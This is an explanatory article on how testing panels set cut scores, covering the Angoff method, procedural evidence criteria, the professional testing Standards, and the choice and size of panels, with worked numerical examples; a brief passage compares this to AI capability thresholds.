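# Procedural evidence for cut scores: choosing, training and questioning the panel, and documenting its work

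## How a panel of judges produces a cut score

A cut score is the point on a test's score scale that separates two categories of result, such as pass and fail. Licensing boards use cut scores to decide who may practise medicine or law, and school systems use them to sort pupils into levels such as basic, proficient and advanced. Standard setting is the organised process of choosing a cut score. It usually relies on a panel of people who know the subject and the test takers. The organisers combine the panellists' individual judgements into a single score.

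Moving a cut score can change many results at once. In June 1998 the US National Institutes of Health lowered its threshold for being overweight from a body mass index of 28 to 25, or from about 170 pounds to about 155 for an adult five feet six inches tall. The change reclassified some 29 million Americans as overweight, as the measurement specialist Michael Kane recounted in The Bar Examiner (2002), a magazine about exams for admission to legal practice.

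Kane then restated a distinction he had first drawn in 1994. A performance standard is the conceptual version of the required level, a description in words of the performance that is adequate for some purpose. A cut score (Kane's term is "passing score") is the operational version, the point on the score scale that represents that level. For example, most people would accept that a lifeguard must be able to swim out and bring back an unconscious person, but they might disagree about how far, how fast and with how heavy a body. Anyone defending a cut score must therefore argue both that the number reflects the performance standard and that the standard suits the decision. Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004) observed in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Performance Standards* that many writers also use "performance standard" for the number, so it is worth checking which meaning an author intends.

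### A small Angoff study

One common way to turn a description of the standard into a cut score is the Angoff method, named after William Angoff, who described it in 1971 and credited it to Ledyard Tucker. Panelists go through the test one item (one question) at a time and estimate the probability that a borderline examinee would answer it correctly. In his main text, Angoff asked only for a yes or no on each item. The version with probabilities appeared in a footnote, and practitioners adopted that version, according to Cizek's 1996 teaching text, *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Passing Scores*.

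Pitoniak (2002), in *Investigation of two standard setting methods for a licensure examination*, defines the borderline examinee as an imagined person who has just enough knowledge or skill to meet the performance standard. Panelists need to picture this person rather than the typical passing candidate, because the cut has to fall where the weakest person who deserves to pass becomes indistinguishable from the strongest who deserves to fail. Lorrie Shepard suggested in 1980 that panelists might begin with the slips they make themselves, which are consistent with competence, and work towards the point where errors become too numerous to excuse. Two panelists who imagine different people are in effect answering different questions, and Shepard argued in *Standard Setting Issues and Methods* that the validity of the result depends on this mental picture.

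Suppose that three panelists rate a test of five multiple-choice items, each with four options and worth one point. The numbers here are invented.

| Item | Panelist A | Panelist B | Panelist C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| **Sum** | **3.30** | **3.70** | **2.60** |

Panelist A thinks that a borderline examinee has a 90 percent chance of answering item 1 correctly, meaning that 90 out of 100 such examinees would get it right. An examinee with a 0.90 chance on a one-point item earns 0.90 points on average, so the sum of a panelist's column is the total score the panelist expects from a borderline examinee. The facilitator, who trains the panel and runs its meeting but gives no ratings, then averages the three sums to get the cut score, (3.30 + 3.70 + 2.60) / 3 = 3.20.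 In symbols, if *p*ᵢⱼ is panelist *j*'s estimate on item *i* and there are *J* panelists, the cut score is (1/*J*) Σⱼ Σᵢ *p*ᵢⱼ.

Nobody can score 3.20 on this test. Cizek advises rounding up in such cases, because a score of 3 would fall short, so the working cut score becomes 4 out of 5. With so few items, rounding raises the requirement considerably, from 64 percent to 80 percent, though it would matter very little on a test of a hundred items.

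Even this small study requires several choices beyond the arithmetic. The organisers could use the median of the three sums, 3.30, to reduce the influence of one extreme panelist. They could tell panelists that an estimate for a four-option item should not ordinarily fall below 0.25, the chance of a lucky guess. Panelist C's estimate for item 5 is already at that level. The most important choice is who serves on the panel. Three panelists who shared C's view would produce a cut score of 2.60, which rounds up to 3, so an examinee with three correct answers would pass instead of failing under the cut score above.

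Estimating how an imaginary person would do on a question is also hard. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, think the task is hypothetical enough to need checking against figures on how real test takers performed. A 1993 report for the US National Academy of Education examined the use of a modified Angoff method on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US-wide programme of school tests. It concluded that the method was "fundamentally flawed", partly because panelists seemed unable to form and maintain an idea of the borderline examinee. Three years later, Cizek wrote that researchers had done little to test that claim, and expected the method to stay in wide use.

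### Who recommends and who decides

The panel's cut score is a recommendation. Several parties do the work around it, and much of what later counts as evidence about the cut score concerns whether each party did its part.

An authority, such as a state board of education or a licensing agency, first decides why a cut score is needed, how many categories there should be and roughly what each one means. People who know the subject then write performance level descriptions, which are fuller accounts of what someone in each category knows and can do, and the authority approves them. Managers hired by the authority choose the method and select the panelists. The facilitator explains the task and lets the panelists practise it before they make their judgments. Pitoniak points out that this division of labour matches Kane's distinction: setting the performance standard is a matter of policy, and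 the standard-setting study begins only once there is a standard to translate into a cut score.

The panel's result then goes to the adopting body, the authority that accepts, changes or rejects it, which is often the same authority that started the process. Zieky and Perie call the panel's result a provisional cut score and the adopted one an operational cut score. The adopting body has legitimate reasons to depart from the panel. Every cut score produces two kinds of error, passing people who deserve to fail and failing people who deserve to pass, and moving the score to reduce one kind increases the other. It is clear which error is worse for airline pilots but not for school pupils, and Zieky and Perie treat the choice as a question of values that data cannot settle. A board that received the 3.20 from the example might adopt 4, or it might decide that failing a capable candidate does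 more harm than passing a weak one and adopt 3. Either decision could be reasonable if the board gives its reasons and does not present the number as the panel's.

### Why there is no true cut score to find

The measurement researcher Richard Jaeger held in 1989 that no correct cut score exists, except perhaps in the minds of the people giving the judgements. Shepard had written much the same in 1984, describing the standard as a psychological construct in the judges' minds. Jaeger noted that much early work on standard setting had assumed, often without saying so, that a correct cut score exists somewhere on the scale, that each panelist's sum is an imperfect reading of it, and that a larger or better panel would come closer. Cizek, who quotes both Jaeger and Shepard, reports that a growing number of specialists had come to reject this view.

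The newer view rests on the observation that competence in most fields comes in degrees. No gap in the distribution of lawyers or fourth-grade readers separates the competent from the incompetent, so a cut score imposes a line on a continuum, and people just above it are, in Shepard's phrase, "virtually indistinguishable" from people just below. Adding panelists makes the average steadier, but it is still the average opinion of people like those panelists, and a different population of equally qualified people may hold a different one. A second method can't confirm that the cut score is correct either. Different methods tend to give different cut scores for the same test, with nothing to show which is wrong, and Cizek and colleagues note that even if two methods agreed, this would demonstrate precision but not accuracy.

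The purpose of a decision can greatly narrow the range of reasonable cut scores. Kane argued in The Bar Examiner that if a job regularly involves lifting 50-pound loads, a requirement that new workers be able to lift 50 pounds has an obvious basis. A mathematics test for high school graduation has no such basis, because some graduates will study engineering and others will need only arithmetic. Most professional examinations probably fall between these two cases. The charge that cut scores are arbitrary is strongest when the purpose of the decision does little to narrow the range.

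If there is no true cut score, nobody can validate a chosen one by measuring its error. People who have to defend a cut score must argue in another way, and much of their argument concerns how the score was set. In 1993 Cizek defined standard setting by its procedure, on the model of due process in law, as the proper following of a rational system of rules, laid down in advance, that ends in a number. Legal due process also requires a fundamentally fair outcome, and Cizek and colleagues concede that a purely procedural definition does not deal with the outcome.

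### Procedural, internal and external evidence

Kane's framework for evaluating cut scores, which much of the field has adopted, sorts the available evidence by where it comes from.

Procedural evidence shows that the process was suitable and that the organisers carried it out properly. For example, they may give panelists a short questionnaire after training, before any of their ratings count, and find that all of them understood who the borderline examinee was supposed to be. Specialists have listed what else such evidence should cover.

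Internal evidence comes from the judges' ratings. In an example from Cizek, 13 judges rated 10 items twice, with a chance to reconsider in between. Their individual cut scores ranged from 57 to 82 percent correct in the first round and from 63 to 79 percent in the second, and the standard deviation fell from 6.90 to 4.65 percentage points. The recommended cut score rose only slightly, from 72.6 to 73.8 percent. Closer agreement gives the result some support, but Cizek warns that one dominant member of the group could have produced the agreement.

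External evidence comes from outside the study, for instance from another test of the same ability. Cizek and colleagues imagine a state whose new reading test classes 72 percent of eighth-grade pupils as proficient, while NAEP classes 39 percent of the same grade as proficient. If both tests cover similar content, at least one of the cut scores looks wrong. The comparison cannot show which, and panels set NAEP's cut scores too. Many testing programmes cannot make such a comparison because no second measure of the same people exists.

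The three kinds of evidence do not always agree. In a study supported by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, Pitoniak compared two newer methods, Direct Consensus and Item Cluster, on a licensing examination. Two panels used each method. In their questionnaires, panelists were more positive about Direct Consensus, and it led to estimated passing rates closer to the examination's usual ones, but its two panels arrived at inconsistent cut scores. The Item Cluster panels set consistent but low cut scores, and panelists said they had made little use of the full profiles of examinees' answers, on which the method depends.

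### AI capability triggers

An AI capability trigger is a stated level of AI capability, often tied to an evaluation result, at which a developer or regulator must act, perhaps by adding safeguards or holding back a release. As with a cut score, someone has to turn a level described in words into a point on a scale of results, and then treat systems on either side of that point differently. Suppose a developer promises to act once a model could give a novice substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. That promise corresponds to the performance standard, and a rule to act when the model answers 60 percent of a set of laboratory questions correctly corresponds to the cut score. The evaluation can show whether the model has reached 60 percent, but someone has to judge whether help becomes substantial at 60 percent or at 45.

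## Where the procedural criteria come from and what they require

In the 1980s, researchers who compared cut scores got discouraging results. In 1989 Jaeger summarised 12 studies that had used different methods on the same test, yielding 32 pairs of cut scores. On average the higher cut score in a pair was 5.3 times the lower, and in the most extreme pair it was 42 times. Kaftandjieva (2004) reports in *Standard Setting*, a guide written for the Council of Europe on linking language examinations to a common scale, that some specialists responded that different instructions to judges will naturally produce different numbers. Kaftandjieva finds this reassuring but unsatisfactory, since shoppers expect the same five apples to weigh about the same on any shop's scales.

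Specialists could not tell which method was at fault, so they began to examine how panels had done their work. In the United States, opponents of high-stakes examinations could also challenge the cut scores in court, which gave testing organisations a practical reason to keep better records.

### Two definitions

Kane's 1994 definition of procedural evidence covers both "the appropriateness of the procedures used and the quality of the implementation". A study can do well on one and badly on the other. Organisers might run an Angoff meeting flawlessly for an examination that consists of a single essay, which has no right answer whose probability panelists could estimate. Or they might choose a suitable method but allow only ten minutes to explain it.

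In 2001 Kane added the modest claim that a sound procedure, used systematically and with some checks on the results, "encourages us to have faith in the results". But Pitoniak notes that Kane also thought the procedure is often a testing organisation's main source of evidence.

Cizek's 1993 definition of standard setting, which draws an analogy to due process, includes following the rules. The rules must be "prescribed", so a panel cannot settle them as it goes along. They must also be "rational", which would rule out choosing the cut score at random, even if the organisers had announced that method in advance. According to Kaftandjieva, Cizek holds that standard setting as a whole depends on people's ability to derive procedures rationally, apply them consistently and describe them explicitly. By 2004 she regarded this as the prevailing view in the field.

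Neither definition tells an organiser what to do on the day of the meeting. For that, most people turn to a list of steps.

### Hambleton's steps

Ronald Hambleton, a measurement researcher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and one of Pitoniak's supervisors, published an outline in 1998 of how panel studies typically run. Pitoniak sets it out in eleven steps:

1. Choose a large panel that represents the groups with a stake in the result.
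2. Choose a method, prepare the training materials and settle the agenda.
3. Prepare descriptions of the performance categories.
4. Train the panelists in the method and let them practise giving ratings.
5. Collect the first ratings.
6. Hold a discussion, using data on how real examinees performed and feedback on how consistent the ratings are.
7. Collect a second set of ratings (optional).
8. Average the ratings to get a cut score.
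9. Show the panel what the cut score would mean for examinees, such as how many would pass (optional).
10. Revise the cut score if necessary, then ask panelists to evaluate the process and say how confident they are in the result.
11. Compile technical documentation.

Cizek and colleagues adapted this into ten steps. Their version has no separate step for data on pass rates, and it gives the panelists' evaluation its own step. It also no longer labels the second round of ratings "optional". If the steps are used as a checklist, a study with a single round would therefore satisfy the original version but not the adapted one.

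The versions also differ on who should write the descriptions in step 3. Pitoniak allows for descriptions from policy makers or an earlier meeting, and for ones the organisers write at the start of the study. Cizek and colleagues think it highly desirable for a separate committee to write them in advance and for the policy-making body to approve them. Panelists who write the description are partly choosing the standard they are supposed to translate into a cut score.

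Hambleton's steps describe activities, and organisers can complete all of them badly. In 2001 Hambleton published questions for evaluating a completed study, such as whether the panel was large and representative enough and whether the panelists had suitable training. These questions come closer to criteria, but the reviewer must still decide what counts as "enough" or "suitable".

### Pitoniak's five criteria

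Pitoniak gathered criteria from several researchers and sorted them under Kane's three kinds of evidence. Five of the criteria concern procedure: explicitness, practicability, implementation, feedback and documentation. She applied the criteria to her own study, in which 16 accountants, split into two panels, spent a day setting cut scores for shortened versions of one section of the US examination for certified public accountants (CPAs). She openly reports where the study fell short of its plan, which makes it a good source of examples.

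Explicitness is the degree to which the organisers stated the purposes and the process clearly before the study began. A reviewer needs that plan to compare with what happened. Wim van der Linden, who defined the criterion in 1995, argued that without it nobody could communicate the results meaningfully and the other criteria would be very difficult to apply.

Guidance from the Center for Assessment (2021), a US organisation that advises on testing programmes, shows how specific a plan can be. If 12 panelists set the grade 4 cut scores together and then split into two groups of six, one for grade 3 and one for grade 5, the plan should state that 12 people will judge the grade 4 cut scores but only six will judge each of the others, and explain why. A plan that promised "a panel of 12" for all three grades would not meet this requirement.

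The plan should also specify how ratings will be turned into a cut score. Pitoniak's Item Cluster method allowed three ways of doing this, and she weighed their merits after seeing the results. That is reasonable in research on a new method, but a licensing board that did the same could pick whichever formula gave the number it preferred. In Pitoniak's study, the choice moved a panel's average by less than one point.

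Practicability concerns how easy the procedure is to carry out and analyse, and whether the people who rely on the result can understand and believe in it. The idea comes from Ronald Berk, who argued in 1986 that technical soundness was not sufficient. Pitoniak's Direct Consensus method did well on this criterion. Panelists estimated how many questions in each group a borderline candidate would answer correctly, saw the totals on a screen, and agreed on a cut score before they left. With the Item Cluster method, panelists rated long series of answer patterns and left without knowing the cut score, which seemed to make some of them uncomfortable. Pitoniak thought the calculations might make staff at a busy licensing agency hesitate.

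Convenience alone is a weak reason to choose this method, however, because it was also the less consistent of the two. Its two panels set cut scores of 74 and 67 percent correct, while the Item Cluster panels differed by only one to three percentage points, depending on the formula.

Implementation is the broadest criterion. It covers whether the organisers were reasonable, systematic and rigorous in selecting and training the panelists, defining the performance standard, and collecting the data. Pitoniak's study met parts of this criterion, since panelists rated everything more than once, saw figures on real candidates' performance, and could discuss their ratings.

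Other parts went less well. The recruitment rules called for accountants with three to seven years of experience who were supervising new CPAs, but the average experience on each panel was 9.3 years, and two panelists had supervised no new CPAs in the past two years. One of those two set the highest individual cut score on their panel and kept it after the discussion. One panelist is weak evidence, but recruitment rules are meant to prevent this kind of effect. Another panelist left early in the afternoon. The schedule allowed 15 minutes to explain what a minimally competent CPA is, and Pitoniak concluded that the definition was adequate but perhaps deserved more time.

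Perhaps the most serious lapse appears elsewhere in the thesis, in Pitoniak's discussion of why the two Direct Consensus panels disagreed. Some members of the morning panel believed candidates should get about 75 percent of the questions right, apparently because they thought this was the examination's official policy. The facilitators noticed only late in the session, and the panel settled on 34 questions out of 46, or 74 percent. In the afternoon session, the facilitators dealt with the same belief much earlier, and that panel chose 30 out of 45, or 67 percent. Pitoniak treats the episode as a caution about the method's consistency, but it would fit equally well under implementation, since the training had not corrected a misunderstanding that probably affected the cut score.

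An observer can help catch such lapses. North Carolina's state education department (NCDPI) had a specialist watch a standard-setting workshop and report any departures from the plan. The specialist was also a technical adviser to the department, and so knew the plan well but was somewhat less independent. In the report, the specialist expressed confidence in the recommended cut scores unless the panelists' own evaluations indicated otherwise.

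The feedback criterion covers those evaluations, which concern how far panelists trust the process and the resulting cut score. (The feedback that facilitators give panelists on their ratings belongs under implementation.) In Pitoniak's survey, seven of the 15 panelists who answered had very high confidence in the Direct Consensus cut score, while only one of 16 had very high confidence in the ratings they had given with the Item Cluster method. A study that never asked its panelists would plainly fail the criterion. But because the criterion sets no minimum level of confidence, it is unclear whether seven of 15 is enough, or even whether one of 16 is too few.

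Documentation is the extent to which the organisers review and record the features of the study so that others can evaluate it. Pitoniak's thesis contains the agenda with times, the panelists' ratings in each round, the rating forms and the survey answers. She considers both this criterion and explicitness met because academic research routinely includes such documentation. A testing agency has no thesis committee to require either. If an agency published only the name of its method and the final cut score, an outsider could not tell whether the accountants' belief about 75 percent, or a similar belief, had influenced the result.

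Hambleton and Pitoniak wrote the standard-setting chapter in the fourth edition of *Educational Measurement* (2006), the field's main reference handbook, which brought this way of evaluating a study to more readers. Their 2012 chapter with Copella covered the essential steps again, along with ways to assess the reliability of the results. The fifth edition, co-edited by Pitoniak, appeared in December 2025. NCME's *Educational Measurement, Fifth Edition* lists a new chapter by Ferrara, Davis-Becker, Kannan and Reynolds, "Standard Setting: A Cognitive and Social Model". The title suggests a focus on how panelists think and influence one another, which the older lists address only indirectly, through training and discussion.

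### The professional Standards from 1985 to 2014

Individual researchers wrote the lists discussed so far. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* have more authority because three American organisations issue them jointly: the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), the American Psychological Association (APA) and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). Pitoniak observes that courts as well as measurement specialists often judge cut scores by whether a testing programme followed published guidelines of this kind.

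The 1985 edition's requirements were brief. Under Standard 6.9, anyone who used a cut score to select, classify or certify people had to present the method and rationale in a manual or report. Standard 2.10 called for an estimate of measurement error near the cut score. Standard 10.9 warned against basing cut scores for personnel decisions solely on recommendations in a test manual. Kaftandjieva compared the 1985 and 1999 editions and found nothing in the earlier one about training judges.

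The 1999 edition gave cut scores much more attention. Its main requirements were these:

- Standard 4.19 required clear documentation of the rationale and procedures behind a cut score.
- Standard 4.20 called for cut scores that rest, "when feasible", on sound data about how test performance relates to relevant outside criteria.
- Standard 4.21 required a process that lets judges bring their knowledge and experience to bear "in a reasonable way".
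- Standard 1.7 required a full description of how the organisers chose expert judges and obtained their judgments, including the judges' qualifications, any training and instructions, and the level of agreement.

Kaftandjieva cites Standards 4.21 and 1.7 as evidence that the profession had recognised the need to train judges, but their wording supports a weaker conclusion. Standard 1.7 requires organisers to describe whatever training they gave, and Standard 4.21 does not mention training. The firmer statements are in the discussion before the numbered standards on cut scores. Cizek and colleagues quote passages from it to the effect that judges must understand their task, and that a panel should be large and representative enough that repeating the process would not give a very different result.

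Another standard from 1999 may conflict with Hambleton's outline. Under Standard 14.17, the passing level on a licensing or certification test should depend on the knowledge and skills the occupation needs, and nobody should adjust it to control how many people pass. In Hambleton's ninth step, panelists may see how many examinees would pass, and in the tenth they may revise the cut score. These steps are compatible with the standard if panelists use the figures only to notice that they have misjudged the test's difficulty. But it would be hard to tell from the record of a meeting whether they had used the figures that way or to control how many people passed.

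The current edition dates from August 2014. AERA, APA and NCME's *Standards for educational and psychological testing* (2014) places cut scores in a chapter that also covers scales, norms and the linking of scores. The requirement on rationale and documentation is now Standard 5.21, the one on the judgment process is 5.22, and the one on empirical data is 5.23. The requirement on expert judges, in the *Validity* chapter, moved from 1.7 to 1.9, and only its punctuation has changed since 1999.

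A comment attached to Standard 1.9 makes the standard more exacting. Organisers who report a level of agreement should say whether they measured it before or after a consensus discussion, and whether "agreement" means identical ratings or ratings within a certain number of points. Organisers should also explain why a given kind of person, such as an experienced teacher or a supervisor, counts as an expert for the task.

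Pitoniak's morning panel shows why timing matters. Its members' cut scores ranged from 31 to 35 in the first round and from 33 to 35 just before the final discussion, after which they agreed on 34. A report that gave only the last figure would make their agreement look perfect. According to the comment, experts may properly work towards a consensus, but nobody should then treat their judgments as statistically independent. An estimate of error that assumed eight independent opinions would therefore make the result look more precise than it was.

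AERA, APA and NCME began another revision in 2024 but have not yet published it. Their download page, *Open Access files*, has the 2014 and 1999 editions and nothing later.

### Which requirements a study can fail

A requirement is precise enough for a study to fail it if a reader of the record could point to something missing or contrary to it. The requirements that best meet this test are mostly about disclosure. A reader can easily show that a report leaves out the judges' qualifications, but would struggle to show that a process did not let judges use their knowledge "in a reasonable way", because almost any organiser could defend almost any meeting in those terms. As a result, a mediocre study with a frank and complete report may satisfy more of the numbered standards than a careful study whose organisers wrote little down.

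Some requirements sound measurable but have no threshold. The discussion of cut scores in the 1999 *Standards* refers to results that would not "vary greatly" if someone repeated the process. Pitoniak repeated it with Direct Consensus panels, and their cut scores differed by four questions on tests of about 45 questions. Whether that is a great difference depends on how many candidates score in that range and what happens to them, and the *Standards* contain no general rule for deciding.

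Organisers can supply the missing thresholds themselves. Pitoniak could report that two of the 16 panelists were unqualified only because the recruitment rules had specified people who currently supervised new CPAs. If the rules had asked for "suitable accountants", all 16 would have passed. In this sense the other criteria depend on explicitness, as van der Linden suggested, and much of what a reviewer can check depends on how specific the organisers were beforehand.

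The table matches the lists on that basis. Step numbers refer to the eleven-step version of Hambleton's outline, and a dash means the list has no direct counterpart among the items discussed above.

| Requirement | Hambleton's step | Pitoniak's criterion | Standard (1999 → 2014) | Precise enough to fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the process in advance | 2 | Explicitness | — | Yes, if there is no dated plan or the plan omits numbers and formulas |
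| Choose a workable method and give reasons | 2 | Practicability | 4.19 → 5.21 | Yes, if there are no reasons; no, on whether the reasons are good |
| Recruit a large, representative panel | 1 | Implementation | — | No, unless the plan sets a minimum size and mix |
| Describe the judges' selection and qualifications | 11 | Documentation | 1.7 → 1.9 | Yes |
| Define the performance categories | 3 | Implementation | — | Yes, if no description exists; no, on whether it is clear |
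| Train panelists and let them practise | 4 | Implementation | 1.7 → 1.9 (describe any training) | Yes, if there was no practice; no, on whether training was adequate |
| Let judges use their knowledge reasonably | 5 to 7 | Implementation | 4.21 → 5.22 | No |
| Use data that relate scores to outside criteria | — | — | 4.20 → 5.23 | Rarely, because of exceptions such as "when feasible" |
| Ask panelists about the process and their confidence | 10 | Feedback | — | Yes, if nobody asked; no, on how much confidence is enough |
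| Report agreement among judges | 6 | Documentation | 1.7 → 1.9 | Yes, including whether the figure comes from before or after discussion |
| Document the rationale and procedures | 11 | Documentation | 4.19 → 5.21 | Yes, for items that are missing; no, on whether the account is clear |

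## Choosing the panel: who sits on it and how many

Hambleton's outline begins with choosing a large panel that represents the groups with a stake in the result. Organisers still have to decide how large the panel should be, which groups count, and how a dozen people can represent them. These decisions can change the cut score, because qualified people disagree. *Evaluating the Quality of Ratings Obtained from Standard-Setting Judges* reports that nine judges who rated 213 multiple-choice items from a certification examination for nurses differed significantly over which items were essential.

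### From a population to a panel

Before inviting anyone, organisers should specify the population of qualified judges. Jaeger and Keller-McNulty (1991), in *Procedures for Eliciting and Using Judgments of the Value of Observed Behaviors*, treat this as the first step of the Angoff method, followed by drawing a representative sample. They were advising the US armed forces on tests of job performance, such as whether a new military police officer can restrain a suspect. Without a specified population, nobody can tell who was left out or whose average opinion the panel's cut score is meant to estimate.

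Recruiters can then check candidates against eligibility rules, which Jaeger and Keller-McNulty thought should depend on the method. Angoff panelists need to know how ability varies among examinees and how examinees tend to do on each item. Jaeger and Keller-McNulty would accept instructors at a military school for this role, but preferred people who had watched examinees on the job. For methods that require judges to sort real people into acceptable, borderline and unacceptable groups, they would accept only immediate supervisors, because the judges must have seen each person work.

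Mark Raymond and Jerry Reid proposed a longer list of qualifications in 2001. They wanted judges who know the subject and the examinees, can estimate how difficult items are, and understand both the examinees' opportunity to learn the material and the consequences of the standard. They also wanted the panel as a whole to represent all relevant interests. A recruiter can check subject knowledge and contact with examinees from a work history, but can hardly tell in advance who will be good at estimating difficulty. Organisers therefore have to develop some of these qualities in training, and less qualified panelists will need more of it.

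Research partly supports the emphasis on expertise. In *Methodological and psychometric issues in setting cutoff scores using the Angoff method*, Maurer, Alexander and colleagues (1991) compared expert with non-expert judges. They could estimate the items' true scores, which let them examine accuracy as well as consistency, and their results suggested that expertise mattered. But experts need not be senior. Verhoeven, van der Steeg and colleagues (1999) had eight recent graduates rate 146 items from a medical school test that covers the whole undergraduate curriculum. Recent graduates may remember what students can manage across all those subjects better than a specialist who stopped studying most of them decades ago.

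Recruitment often departs from the rules. For Pitoniak's study, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sent notices to accounting firms asking for volunteers, and contacted accountants who had recently answered a survey about their work. Volunteers received continuing professional education credits. The organisers collected details of each panelist's experience on the morning of the meeting, when it was too late to replace anyone. One panelist had 22 years of experience, although the limit was seven. The organisers could have caught this by sending an eligibility form with the invitation.

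The same study shows why organisers need a way to handle exceptions. One of the two panelists who had supervised no new CPAs in the previous two years said she supervised entry-level accountants who had not yet qualified. She did not meet the rule as written, but such accountants are the people who take the examination, so she may have known the borderline candidate as well as any other panelist did. Organisers could reasonably admit such a person if they recorded the reason before seeing any ratings.

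Organisers also need to balance the panel. *Best Practices for Setting Placement Cut Scores in Postsecondary Education* (Morgan, 2010) advises colleges to set targets for each type of panelist instead of assembling a "convenience" panel. For a test that places students in college courses, the targets might cover gender, ethnicity, length of service and campus. Pitoniak's two panels were well matched, with four men and four women on each and the same average experience, but dividing volunteers evenly between panels does not add the kinds of people who didn't volunteer.

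Organisers should record refusals and dropouts as well as attendance. Suppose they invite 60 accountants and 15 accept. If most of the 45 who refused work in small firms that could not spare them for a day, the panel will mainly reflect large firms, even if every member is fully qualified. A useful record gives the number of people who were invited, accepted, attended and stayed to the end, with the same background details for each group where possible. This is easier with invitations to named people than with an open notice, since nobody knows how many people read a notice and ignored it. The plan should also say whether the ratings of someone who leaves early will count.

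### Two meanings of "representative"

A "representative" panel can mean a fair sample of the qualified judges, so that its average recommended cut score is close to what all of them would have recommended. It can also mean a panel on which everyone affected by the result has a voice. These aims can lead to different panels. If 5 percent of qualified judges work in rural clinics, a fair sample of 12 would often include none of them, while a panel meant to give each group a voice would have a seat reserved for one.

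Jaeger favoured the wider kind of panel. For tests of school students' competency, he described the ideal as "sampling all populations that have a legitimate interest in the outcomes" (reported by Cizek in *Setting Passing Scores*). The argument for this is strong if a cut score is partly a choice about values. Teachers know what pupils can do, but they have no special authority to decide how much mathematics a school leaver ought to know, and the results also affect parents, employers and the pupils themselves.

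Other specialists would restrict the panel to subject experts. Someone who has never taught or supervised borderline examinees can only guess at the probabilities in an Angoff study. Jaeger, writing with Keller-McNulty, accepted that nearly all methods based on judging items need informed judges. The possible exception was a method of his own, in which judges decide whether every successful examinee should be able to answer an item. A layperson can at least have an opinion about that. However, Jaeger and Keller-McNulty expected this method to produce impractically high cut scores in the armed forces, because judges would say yes to almost everything in the procedures manual.

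Cizek's compromise is to choose stakeholders who also know the subject and the people taking the test. Morgan applies much the same idea to colleges, where most panelists should teach the subject at the institutions that will use the cut score. Some might also know about students with disabilities or students still learning English. Employers and school representatives may be worth including when the college needs their support, but usually only one or two.

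Choosing how many panellists come from each group means deciding whose opinions carry more weight. Suppose that teachers would on average set a cut score of 33 and employers 36. A panel of ten teachers and two employers would average 33.5, while one of eight teachers and four employers would average 34. Statistical theory cannot determine which mix is right, because the two groups' averages are not estimates of the same quantity. The organisers should choose the mix before the meeting and explain their choice.

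People without technical knowledge can also take part at another stage, by helping to write or approve the performance standard or by advising the adopting body on which kind of error is worse. An expert panel would then translate the standard into a cut score. This seems a better use of what non-experts know than asking them to estimate item difficulties, but it works only if the standard is described specifically enough to constrain the experts.

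### How many panelists

When a panel is a sample of qualified judges, its average cut score depends partly on who was chosen. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error of the mean, s/√n. Here n is the number of panelists and s is the standard deviation of their individual cut scores, which is roughly how far a typical panelist is from the average.

Pitoniak's thesis includes a sample display of eight panelists' cut scores on a 46-item test: 31, 32, 35, 33, 32, 35, 34 and 32. Their mean is 33. The squared differences from the mean sum to 16. Dividing by 7 (one less than the number of panelists) gives 2.29, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, about 1.51. The standard error is 1.51/√8, or about 0.53 of a point. If organisers repeatedly drew panels of eight from the same population, the panels' means would typically vary by about that much.

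Halving the standard error takes four times as many panelists, because the formula divides by the square root of n. With 32 panelists and the same spread of opinion, the standard error would be 1.51/√32, or about 0.27.

Jaeger and Keller-McNulty suggested two ways to decide whether the standard error is small enough. Ideally, it would be less than half a point on the test, so that about 95 percent of panels would come within a point of the population's average. The panel of eight narrowly misses this target, but ten panelists would meet it.

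If that would take too many people, organisers can compare the panel's standard error with the test's standard error of measurement, which is roughly how much a person's score would vary if they could retake the test without learning anything. If the panel's standard error is half the test's, the overall error is √1.25, or about 1.12, times the test's error alone, because the errors are independent and their squares add. This 12 percent increase may be tolerable. If the panel's standard error is a tenth of the test's, the increase is only 0.5 percent. In studies of the National Teacher Examinations in 1984, which used 20 to 30 judges, the ratio was closer to a tenth than to a half.

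But this comparison can make a small panel look better than it is. Measurement error raises some candidates' scores and lowers others', but an error in the cut score shifts the pass mark in the same direction for everyone. If 500 candidates score 33, a panel that happens to recommend 34 instead of 33 will fail all of them.

### Volunteers and shared influences

The formula assumes that organisers draw panelists at random and that the panelists judge independently. Cizek, citing Jaeger, notes that real panels frequently violate these conditions. Volunteers are not a random sample, and they may well care more about professional standards than their colleagues do. The formula measures only the variation among the panelists who attend, so it does not capture this difference.

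Panelists' judgments usually stop being independent once they discuss them. Kim, Kang and Park (2022), in *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods*, followed 14 doctors through five rounds of judgments on the 320-item Korean medical licensing examination. Between rounds, the panelists discussed their ratings and saw the group's cut score and the pass rate it would produce. The standard error fell from 4.45 points to 0.91, a reduction that would have required about 335 independent judges.

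Over the same five rounds, the average cut score fell from 217 to 199, a drop of more than four times the first standard error. If the final standard error of 0.91 measured how far another panel's result might differ, we would not expect this panel's own result to have moved so far. Some of the change may have come from panelists learning about the items. But Rogers and Ricker warn that discussion and pass-rate figures can pull judgments about what should be towards what already is, and the Korean panel moved towards the existing cut score of 192.

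A meta-analysis by Hurtz and Auerbach found that Angoff panels tended to agree more and set higher cut scores when they discussed their estimates.

A standard statistical correction shows how much shared influences can matter. The standard error becomes (σ/√n) × √(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where σ is the standard deviation of individual cut scores across all the panels that might have met, and ρ is the correlation between members of the same panel. A ρ of 0 means that they share no influence. The table uses a σ of 1.51, from Pitoniak's display, and an invented ρ of 0.2.

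| Panelists | Standard error if independent | Standard error if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 15 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| 25 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 32 | 0.27 | 0.72 |

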